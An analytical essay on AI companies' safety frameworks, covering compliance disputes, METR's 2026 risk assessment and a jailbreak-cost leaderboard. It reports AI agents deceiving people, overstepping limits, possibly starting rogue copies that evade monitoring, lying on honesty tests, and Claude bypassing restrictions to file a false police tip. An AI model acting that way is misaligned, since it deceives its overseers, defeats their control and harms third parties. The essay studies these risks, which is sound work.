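A dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI shows how much compliance with a safety framework can depend on its wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex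 lacked this ability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes the duty hard to check, because long-range autonomy is one of the company's research categories and so has no threshold.

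The later accusation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Forlini, the Midas Project pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview, or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*.

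Forlini describes the newer framework as a commitment to assign every model a tier in each of the four categories. OpenAI's wording is less firm. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but does not say they will include the tier.

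OpenAI states, without any such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Skipping that review for Astra would be a clearer violation, but an outsider could find out about it only from OpenAI's internal records.

### Whether penalties reward vague words

These disputes lend support to the worry that SB 53 encourages companies to make fewer and vaguer commitments, because a company can be fined for breaking its own rules but the law sets no minimum for how strict those rules must be. For example, a commitment to test every three months is easier to violate than a commitment to "regular" testing.

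The effect may not be large. A $1 million fine is small for the biggest developers, and vague wording didn't spare OpenAI from public accusations. The Code also discourages vagueness, since a signatory whose tiers are too vague to measure fails Measure 4.1. A separate legal document may even help a company keep ambitious commitments, because it can put stricter promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

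Zhu's data allow a rough comparison of framework revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. Excluding newly added commitments, 78% of the material changes in revisions before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 72% in revisions since the law took effect. Companies were therefore loosening their frameworks well before California could fine them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite accounts for nearly half of the later weakenings. Without Anthropic's revisions in either period, the share fell from 76% to 60%.

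Companies have also added commitments. Of the 173 new commitments in the revisions Zhu traced, 121 came after the law took effect, 57 of them in Meta's new framework. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its April 2026 revision. There were too few revisions in each period to tell what the law caused, but the figures don't suggest that companies are generally making their frameworks vaguer.

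Some individual changes do fit the worry. Until June 2026, xAI required a model to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before releasing it. The condition was lax, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, but anyone with the test results could check it. xAI replaced it with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security", which is closer to the language of European regulation and much harder to check. xAI published no explanation, so its reasons are unknown.

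Microsoft's change is better documented. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, the minimum under the Code. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken a stronger voluntary commitment. A rule requiring clearer wording would not have prevented this, because the new promise is as precise as the old one.

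## METR's 2026 risk assessment of four developers

Scores, grades and legal comparisons depend mainly on what companies publish, and published text can't settle some questions, such as whether OpenAI reviewed Astra's risk tiers before releasing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information they had not made public. The public report covers all four companies together. It examines whether the AI agents working inside them could already escape human control, rather than whether the companies were following their safety frameworks. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

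### From documents to companies

METR had announced this change of direction a few months earlier, in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. It planned to assess regularly whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. METR would assess each company as an entity and combine the results into public reports on the industry, drawing on capability tests, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation, and information it requested from the companies. It still meant to advise companies on their safety frameworks, but listed that work among "high-priority opportunistic projects" outside its three main lines of research.

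Until then, METR had mostly tested single models around the time of their release. That suits dangers that begin when the public gets a model, such as a novice asking for help with a weapon. Loss of control can begin earlier, because a company may use a new model on its own code and servers before releasing it. The danger depends partly on how widely the company uses the model and how closely it monitors the work, which cannot be learned by testing the model alone. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

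METR had already tried part of the new method on GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model, and its answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. An AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Outside testers who see only a model's final answers have little protection against misleading results or deliberate underperformance.

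### What METR asked for and what it published

The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

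METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before the planned publication date, it sent them a draft, which it described as a notice, not a request for approval. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. It published the report on May 19, nine weeks after the window closed.

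Under these terms, METR could publish a conclusion even if a company blocked publication of some of the facts behind it. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. It also said it had more direct access to non-public information than in previous outside evaluations.

METR designed the process so that it could repeat it at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

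### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's central concept is a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent asked to fix some software might start extra copies of itself on the company's servers and leave them running. METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

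To assess means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered what the companies reported about their internal use of agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When people could easily check progress, as in finding software vulnerabilities or making code run faster, agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

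The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. An agent would need these abilities to keep a rogue deployment going once people were looking for it, so this weakness matters more to METR's conclusion than the engineering results do.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved. These came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests, where agents had cheated. METR rated the incidents on two scales, one for overreach (how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended) and one for deceptiveness (what the agent had done to avoid detection). It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehavior.

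METR's assessment found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This evidence suggests that an agent would be more likely to start a rogue deployment to finish a hard task than to pursue a plan of its own. But the second finding depends on the companies' candor, because METR would not know of an incident that a company neither published nor reported.

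The evidence on opportunity concerns monitoring. METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a system that reads their reasoning is likely to notice harmful plans. METR concluded from information the companies supplied about their models' architecture that none of the top models could reason through many steps without writing them down. It also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning.

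The evidence also includes the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model was doing. METR also ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be.

The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but METR found that they varied in quality and that an attacker could defeat them. It based this partly on a test that a METR researcher ran from inside Anthropic. METR judged that the models of the time would have great difficulty defeating the monitoring.

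METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

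METR wrote "plausibly" and did not claim that any such deployment had taken place. It found that agents would lose to a company that was actively investigating, but a company would investigate only after someone suspected a problem. The finding does not establish how long a small deployment could last at a company where nobody had noticed anything.

METR considers the conclusion a step forward because it bounds the risk without the caveats that METR's earlier projects needed. METR called the report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development.

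### What access cost

METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement and wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. Because the private reports came first, a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn, so more than four companies may have started the assessment.

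Companies' option to withdraw silently weakens METR's conclusion that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment robust. That claim has to hold at every company, but METR could vouch for it only at the four that stayed, and a company with an alarming private report would have had the most reason to leave. A withdrawal couldn't overturn METR's other conclusion, that agents could start small rogue deployments, because it is true if it holds at a single company.

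Companies that stayed could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. It removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims without flagging the removals. METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore see less of the evidence for those conclusions than METR did.

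METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. On its own, this is close to ordinary editorial caution. It would bias the report only if METR was more willing to keep weak claims that made a company look good. Outsiders can't check this because they don't see what METR cut.

METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It gave its overall conclusion for internal agents in general and did not rank the companies. However, it did not keep the companies anonymous throughout, and an appendix includes a section with information from Anthropic.

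METR said it made these choices because it needed strong working relationships with companies. Those relationships influenced both the design, such as the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR depends on AI companies for access rather than direct funding. It is funded by donations, turns down money from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies for its research. A company can withhold its unreleased model and internal data, which METR has no other way to get.

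METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations that METR has done since 2023. METR did twelve in partnership with the developers, all on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. It did the other three without any company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which have released model weights for anyone to download. METR can study public models without permission, but it needs an invitation to study anything a company keeps internal.

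Companies also take a risk when they share secrets with a small nonprofit. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information on February 17, 2026, a day after the assessment window opened. In August, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a company's lawyers might still cite such incidents as a reason to limit what METR can see.

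### Open comparison or inside information

METR could compare twelve named companies in its catalogue without anyone's permission, but the catalogue can't show whether any company's safeguards work. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR reported that real monitoring systems had caught harmful behavior and that their quality varied, but it had agreed to let companies decide which internal facts about them it could publish.

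The loss of open comparison matters. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both expect public comparison to push companies to improve, and an industry-wide finding puts less pressure on a company than ranking last in a table. If one of the four has much better monitoring than the others, outsiders can't cite it as proof that better monitoring is feasible. Investors and regulators also get little help in deciding which company to worry about.

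There are good reasons not to compare the companies besides the one METR gave. A ranking based on private incident reports would discourage candor. A company that told METR about ten incidents would look worse than one that told it about two, even if the second had searched less carefully, and both would learn to report less next time. METR was also asking about the industry as a whole. If agents escaped any one company's control, the consequences could reach people everywhere, so an answer for all four together was useful without a ranking.

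METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite the concessions and called the pilot "an excellent step forward toward a replicable model for third party risk assessment". It also said that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

That defense is persuasive for a first attempt, because the four competitors had no obligation to let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, and METR kept control of the final text. It is less persuasive for a long-term arrangement, because companies with the worst results benefit most from being able to leave silently.

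### What METR has proposed since

METR adopted a clearer rule about redactions in its approach to risk assessment, dated October 14, 2026. A company may still redact non-public information, but METR has the right to disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the pilot, METR had mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal. Its two November 5 publications on Anthropic, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and one on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, follow the new rule.

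METR also published a proposal on what the public needs to know about AI development inside companies and how developers could work with METR to produce and share the evidence. It has three parts:

- alignment, which covers a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
- control, which covers whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without being caught;
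- acceleration, which covers how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside a company.

The first two questions roughly continue the pilot's questions about motive and opportunity, and the question about training addresses a weakness in the pilot's evidence. If training teaches a model to avoid the kinds of misbehavior its developer can detect, a short list of incidents might mean that the model behaves well or that it has become better at hiding misbehavior. METR asked companies about their pace of progress in the pilot, but now treats acceleration as a separate subject. If several developers answered the same questions publicly, outsiders could compare the answers even if METR chose not to.

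Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for putting public evidence first, because the science isn't ready for outside groups to verify safety commitments or audit compliance. Companies don't make standardized claims about loss-of-control risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also find it hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment benchmarks because it is aligned or because training taught it to do well on them. In Cotra's view, nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgment.

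METR's second exercise shows how hard that standard is to meet. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

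That estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Internal data from four companies would help METR tell how much of the speed-up is particular to Anthropic, which a study of one company can miss.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR listed, as far as it could, which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's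 were very uncertain how to put it together.

The terms of METR's work have changed several times within a year, and not always in the same direction. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but neither did so nor redacted anything. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team employee-like access.

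| METR publication | Companies | What METR worked from | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, December 2025 | Twelve | Published frameworks | Nothing beyond their own published text |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four | Internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Silent withdrawal; which non-public facts appeared |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Publication itself, and any part of the text |
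| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic | Internal data, surveys and interviews | Which non-public facts appeared, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted some |

In May, METR wrote that it tentatively planned to run a process similar to the four-company pilot in late 2026. By December 5, it had not published a second report covering several companies. Its list of risk assessment exercises has two entries, and the dates of the second, August to October 2026, match the study of Anthropic. So far METR has examined one company in more depth instead of returning to all four, though it may be planning or conducting another round.

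Money is unlikely to limit METR's risk assessments. In late 2025, METR estimated that each of its main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, and it named risk assessments among the projects they would fund. Time and access are more plausible constraints. The pilot covered four companies in a four-week window, while the Anthropic study took 11 weeks for one company.

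METR's findings describe the agents the four companies were using in March 2026. Since then, METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, has given written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. METR has continued to study Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems, but it has published no later assessment of whether agents at Google or Meta could now sustain a rogue deployment.

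## What the comparisons missed

Most comparisons rely on published text, though METR's risk assessment used evidence from inside four companies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI concede that a company may not follow its published framework, and give xAI's release of Grok 4 as an example.

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI released Grok 4, then its newest frontier model, in July 2025 without a model card. About a week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He pointed to examples of the model looking up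 Elon Musk's views before answering political questions, behavior that xAI had not documented.

xAI published the card on August 20, six weeks after the release and on the same day as the final version of its framework.

Stelling and colleagues write that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. However, the version in force in July was a draft from February (xAI, 2025), and its wording makes a breach hard to prove. The draft covered "future models not currently in development", which excludes Grok 4 if xAI had already begun work on it. xAI also wrote only that it "may publish" certain information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" at major releases. It could have met those terms by sending the results privately to a government agency.

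The case that xAI broke two other promises is stronger. At Seoul it agreed to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but with no deadline, so it could argue that the August card was merely late. In the draft, xAI also said it planned to release an updated framework within three months, but it took six.

The episode did not lower xAI's score for public disclosure of risks. SaferAI gave it 75%, the joint highest score, based on an August text that still contained the words "may publish".

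xAI also changed the card without notice. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on AI Lab Watch's blog, reproduces a paragraph from the first version about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to that paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as did other deployed frontier models. xAI deleted the paragraph within two days and left the card's date unchanged. The reason isn't public and may have been innocent, such as a request from the institute. A comparison of frameworks can show only that xAI, like the other eleven companies, has not promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

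SaferAI leaves model cards out of its scores, but xAI's cards have since become a better guide to what the company discloses than its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12, includes a changelog listing the test results xAI corrected five days later. But the framework xAI (2026) adopted in June no longer mentions sharing benchmark results, so someone who compared only frameworks would conclude that xAI was becoming more secretive.

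### What xAI's thresholds measure

METR's December 2025 catalogue lists xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. SaferAI's researchers write that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Both were describing the August 2025 framework, so they must have differed on what counts as a capability threshold.

The draft lists six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill. For each, xAI gave a threshold of "X%" with an example figure and said it would set the real thresholds in a later version. That version, published in August (xAI, 2025), kept most of the tests but attached no scores to them. Instead, it set two numerical limits for release, one in twenty on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions and one in two on lying in the MASK test.

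METR defines capability thresholds as points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Neither of xAI's conditions fits that definition. The answer rate measures how well the model's refusals and filters work, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens can pass if it doesn't reveal it. The MASK score measures how readily a model lies. METR's evidence for the mark is one sentence from the framework's introduction, where xAI says the document outlines "quantitative thresholds" it may use. METR seems to have counted any number that xAI called a threshold. METR had already given xAI the mark in March 2025, when the example figures in the draft better justified it.

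The August text comes closest to setting a capability threshold for hacking. xAI writes that its models are still less capable at offensive hacking than a human professional, and that it therefore relies on ordinary refusals to prevent misuse. This implies that a model at the professional level would need more protection, but xAI doesn't commit to any.

By METR's own definition, SaferAI is right about the final version, and xAI's mark for capability thresholds should be removed. That would leave eight companies credited with them and reduce xAI's total from six elements to five, the same as Naver and NVIDIA.

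SaferAI overstates what the draft contained, however, because the figures were only examples. It is also unclear, as the AI Lab Watch post points out, whether they would have applied to Grok with its safeguards on or off. xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's performance stayed within the thresholds, which suggests that it meant to test the model with them on. The scores in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) come from tests with the safeguards off, so the table below shows how far Grok 4's abilities exceeded the examples but can't establish a breach.

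| Test | Example threshold in the draft | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 60% | 22.1% |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on biosecurity) | 65% | 87% | not given |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 47% | 38.4% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% | not given |
| WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity) | 50% | 79% | not given |

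Grok 4 exceeded the example for every test in the table, and the card gives no result for the sixth test, LAB-Bench. In response to the biology scores, xAI wrote that it had added filters against biological weapons to all its products because of the model's strong capabilities. In effect, xAI acted as if the model had crossed a threshold that the company's framework didn't contain.

xAI (2025) kept both release conditions in its December 2025 framework, which it says complies with SB 53. It also repeated its August plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but it hadn't added any. The June 2026 version refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures.

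### A limit of one lie in two

A threshold can be clearly present but too lax to matter, as with xAI's honesty condition. SaferAI acknowledges that its method can't detect this problem.

MASK tests a model on the same fact twice, once with a neutral question and once in a situation that rewards a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer contradicts its neutral answer, the test counts a lie. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which met xAI's condition for release. The other 57% could include evasions and refusals as well as honest answers, because MASK counts these separately. According to the AI Lab Watch post, an earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

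The post treats the choice of test as a bigger mistake than the number. MASK tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. The greatest danger from a misaligned model is that it will behave well whenever it suspects a test and pursue its own aims later, and such a model could score perfectly on MASK. xAI partly concedes this, writing in its framework that a system may change its behavior when it recognizes a test.

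Readers can't tell whether Grok 4 met the condition on restricted questions. The Grok 4 card reports that the model answered between 0% and 1% of a broad set of criminal requests, but it gives no result for the biology and chemistry questions that the condition covers. The post reports that about a week after xAI published the card, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent. It had stopped doing so by the following week.

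These weaknesses hardly show in the comparisons. METR counts the condition on restricted questions as a commitment to halt deployment, and SaferAI gave xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same score for risk analysis and evaluation.

In xAI's defense, no benchmark available at the time could give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, a point the post also makes. By publishing a figure, xAI at least gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

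### Anthropic's entry after version 2.2

METR and SaferAI both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by November 2026 METR's own index had reached version 3.4.

The comparisons' account of Anthropic's commitment to pause is out of date. SaferAI reads version 2.2 as committing Anthropic to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. METR likewise credits Anthropic with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a promise to delay, which can lapse once a rival catches up.

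Such a delay doesn't meet METR's definition of a commitment to halt development, because Anthropic could resume before the right mitigations were ready. On a strict reading, Anthropic would lose credit for that element and have eight, the same as Amazon and one fewer than G42, Microsoft and Meta.

But METR hasn't always applied its definitions strictly. It gave NVIDIA the same mark for a clause about pausing development "when necessary". If METR were equally lenient with Anthropic, the company would keep all nine elements, and the table would not show a retreat that the AI Safety Index treated as one of its main findings. Updating the catalogue would correct the quotation, but the change might still not appear in the table, which marks only whether an element is present.

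METR and SaferAI both state which version they used, so neither misleads a careful reader. Old entries also remain useful as a baseline, because critics need the earlier wording to show that a company has weakened it. But they mislead readers when someone cites them as current policy. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between February and May 2026, so an annual comparison is likely to be out of date for most of the year.

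### Companies with nothing to compare

In December 2025, METR listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

SaferAI adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers four of these eight companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. None scored higher than a D- in the safety framework domain, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still hadn't published a framework. The comparisons in the earlier sections don't cover the other four, so their safety practices have received even less scrutiny than those of the lowest-scoring companies.

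This omission skews the results, because SaferAI's median of 18% covers only companies that kept their promise to publish. If the six signatories that had published nothing were scored as zeros, the median of all 18 would be the average of the ninth and tenth scores, 16% and 11%, or about 13%. Cohere, which is last with 8%, would rank above six companies that had made the same promise.

METR and SaferAI compare published frameworks. They name the companies that have none, which is about as much as their method allows. Those companies may still have internal policies, and the EU's AI Office may hold frameworks that the public has never seen.

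The companies missing from the comparisons matter especially for misuse. Someone whose request one model refuses can try another, so careful frameworks at twelve companies offer little protection if a capable model from a thirteenth will help.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own use of the model. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

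Fortune reported one of the incidents, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of METR's nine elements would have flagged this risk in advance. Capability thresholds concern abilities such as helping to build weapons, and a model needs no such ability to fill in a web form. The commitments to halt development or deployment depend on those thresholds. Weight security and deployment mitigations protect models against thieves and malicious users, but nobody had stolen or misused Claude. Accountability covers whether a company follows its own policy, which it can do even if its model submits a false tip.

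The elements on testing are more relevant. They encourage companies to test often and to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools like a web browser. But without controls on what the model can reach, more thorough testing creates more chances for incidents like this one.

SaferAI's criteria do a little better. Under escalation procedures, Anthropic scored 50%, partly for a commitment to develop internal procedures for safety incidents. That commitment shows that Anthropic planned to respond to incidents, but not how quickly it would notice one or tell the people affected. The AI Safety Index's indicator for serious incidents can count them only after they become public. METR's Frontier Risk Report looked directly at how agents misbehave inside companies, but it didn't compare the companies.

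The best defense of the frameworks is that companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 sets a similar threshold, and a false tip that nobody acted on falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

This defense works for the tip but less well for Claude's behavior. A model that works around a restriction to finish a harmless task might do the same with more dangerous tools, and comparisons that cover only catastrophic abilities would miss the early examples. Companies have also begun to write about incidents. In its June 2026 framework, xAI describes how it detects and investigates them, and promises to report them to the authorities when the law requires it. A future comparison could therefore cover incident handling, including how soon each company promises to inform outsiders.

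### Testing the models instead

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, compares companies by testing their models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) announced a ranking of models by how well their safeguards resist misuse.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four models, using several hundred thousand prompts. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one, with a higher cost indicating stronger safeguards.

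| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

The two ends of the table differ by a factor of at least 240, but little in the frameworks suggests such a gap. METR credits all four companies with deployment mitigations. SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same score of 40% for their safeguards against misuse, but Google's model was at least 46 times cheaper to break than the other two. SaferAI scored the 2025 frameworks and FAR.AI tested models from 2026, so Google's safeguards may have changed in between, but it is more likely that a written description of safeguards doesn't show how well they work.

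Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines the attacks that any frontier model should be able to withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers' deployed defenses already stop, so a company that falls below it can't easily say that the defenses are impractical. SaferAI's peer ceiling applies the same logic to written commitments, but FAR.AI's standard sets a minimum.

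The standard addresses a gap in the frameworks. SaferAI found that no company came close to stating a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

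FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also deliberately left some known attacks out of the tests. The costs measure how hard an attack is to find, not how much the answers would help a criminal, which also depends on what the model knows.

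The leaderboard covers much less than a framework does. It tests safeguards against misuse but not weight security, governance, loss of control, or models that a company uses only internally. All four models come from companies that have published frameworks, so the first edition adds no information about the companies that METR and SaferAI leave out. A newer tracker, described by Whitehead (2026) in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, may help with that. It measures how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which is closer to the problem Anthropic disclosed. The models' results differed widely, and models with openly available weights did worst.

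### Why written promises still matter

FAR.AI can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but it can't show that the developer broke a promise, because FAR.AI set the standard itself. Outsiders need a written commitment from a developer before they can accuse it of breaking one.

xAI provided an example a week after it published its final framework, when it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records, the model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, far above the limit of 50%. xAI did not directly acknowledge a violation. It argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant.

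Those arguments may be reasonable, and xAI had left itself some room with its clause on weighing a release's benefits against benchmark results. But anyone outside the company could see that the model had exceeded the published limit, and xAI had to explain why it had released the model anyway. Although the limit was badly chosen and far too lax, outsiders could still use it to identify the one release that exceeded it.

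The changelog for the Grok 4.6 card shows that xAI still runs MASK, but the same comparison is no longer possible because xAI's framework no longer contains a limit for the result.

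## Whether comparing frameworks leads to auditing compliance

Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its own limit because xAI published both the limit and the test result. Only the company has the records needed to check most promises in its safety framework, so checking them takes a compliance audit. METR and SaferAI seem like natural candidates to do one because they have studied the frameworks more closely than almost anyone.

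### What an audit needs

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* as a practical guide because they couldn't find one. They distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risks. They use "review" for voluntary checks and "audit" for legally required ones, which tend to be more formal. The fourteen authors include researchers from METR and SaferAI.

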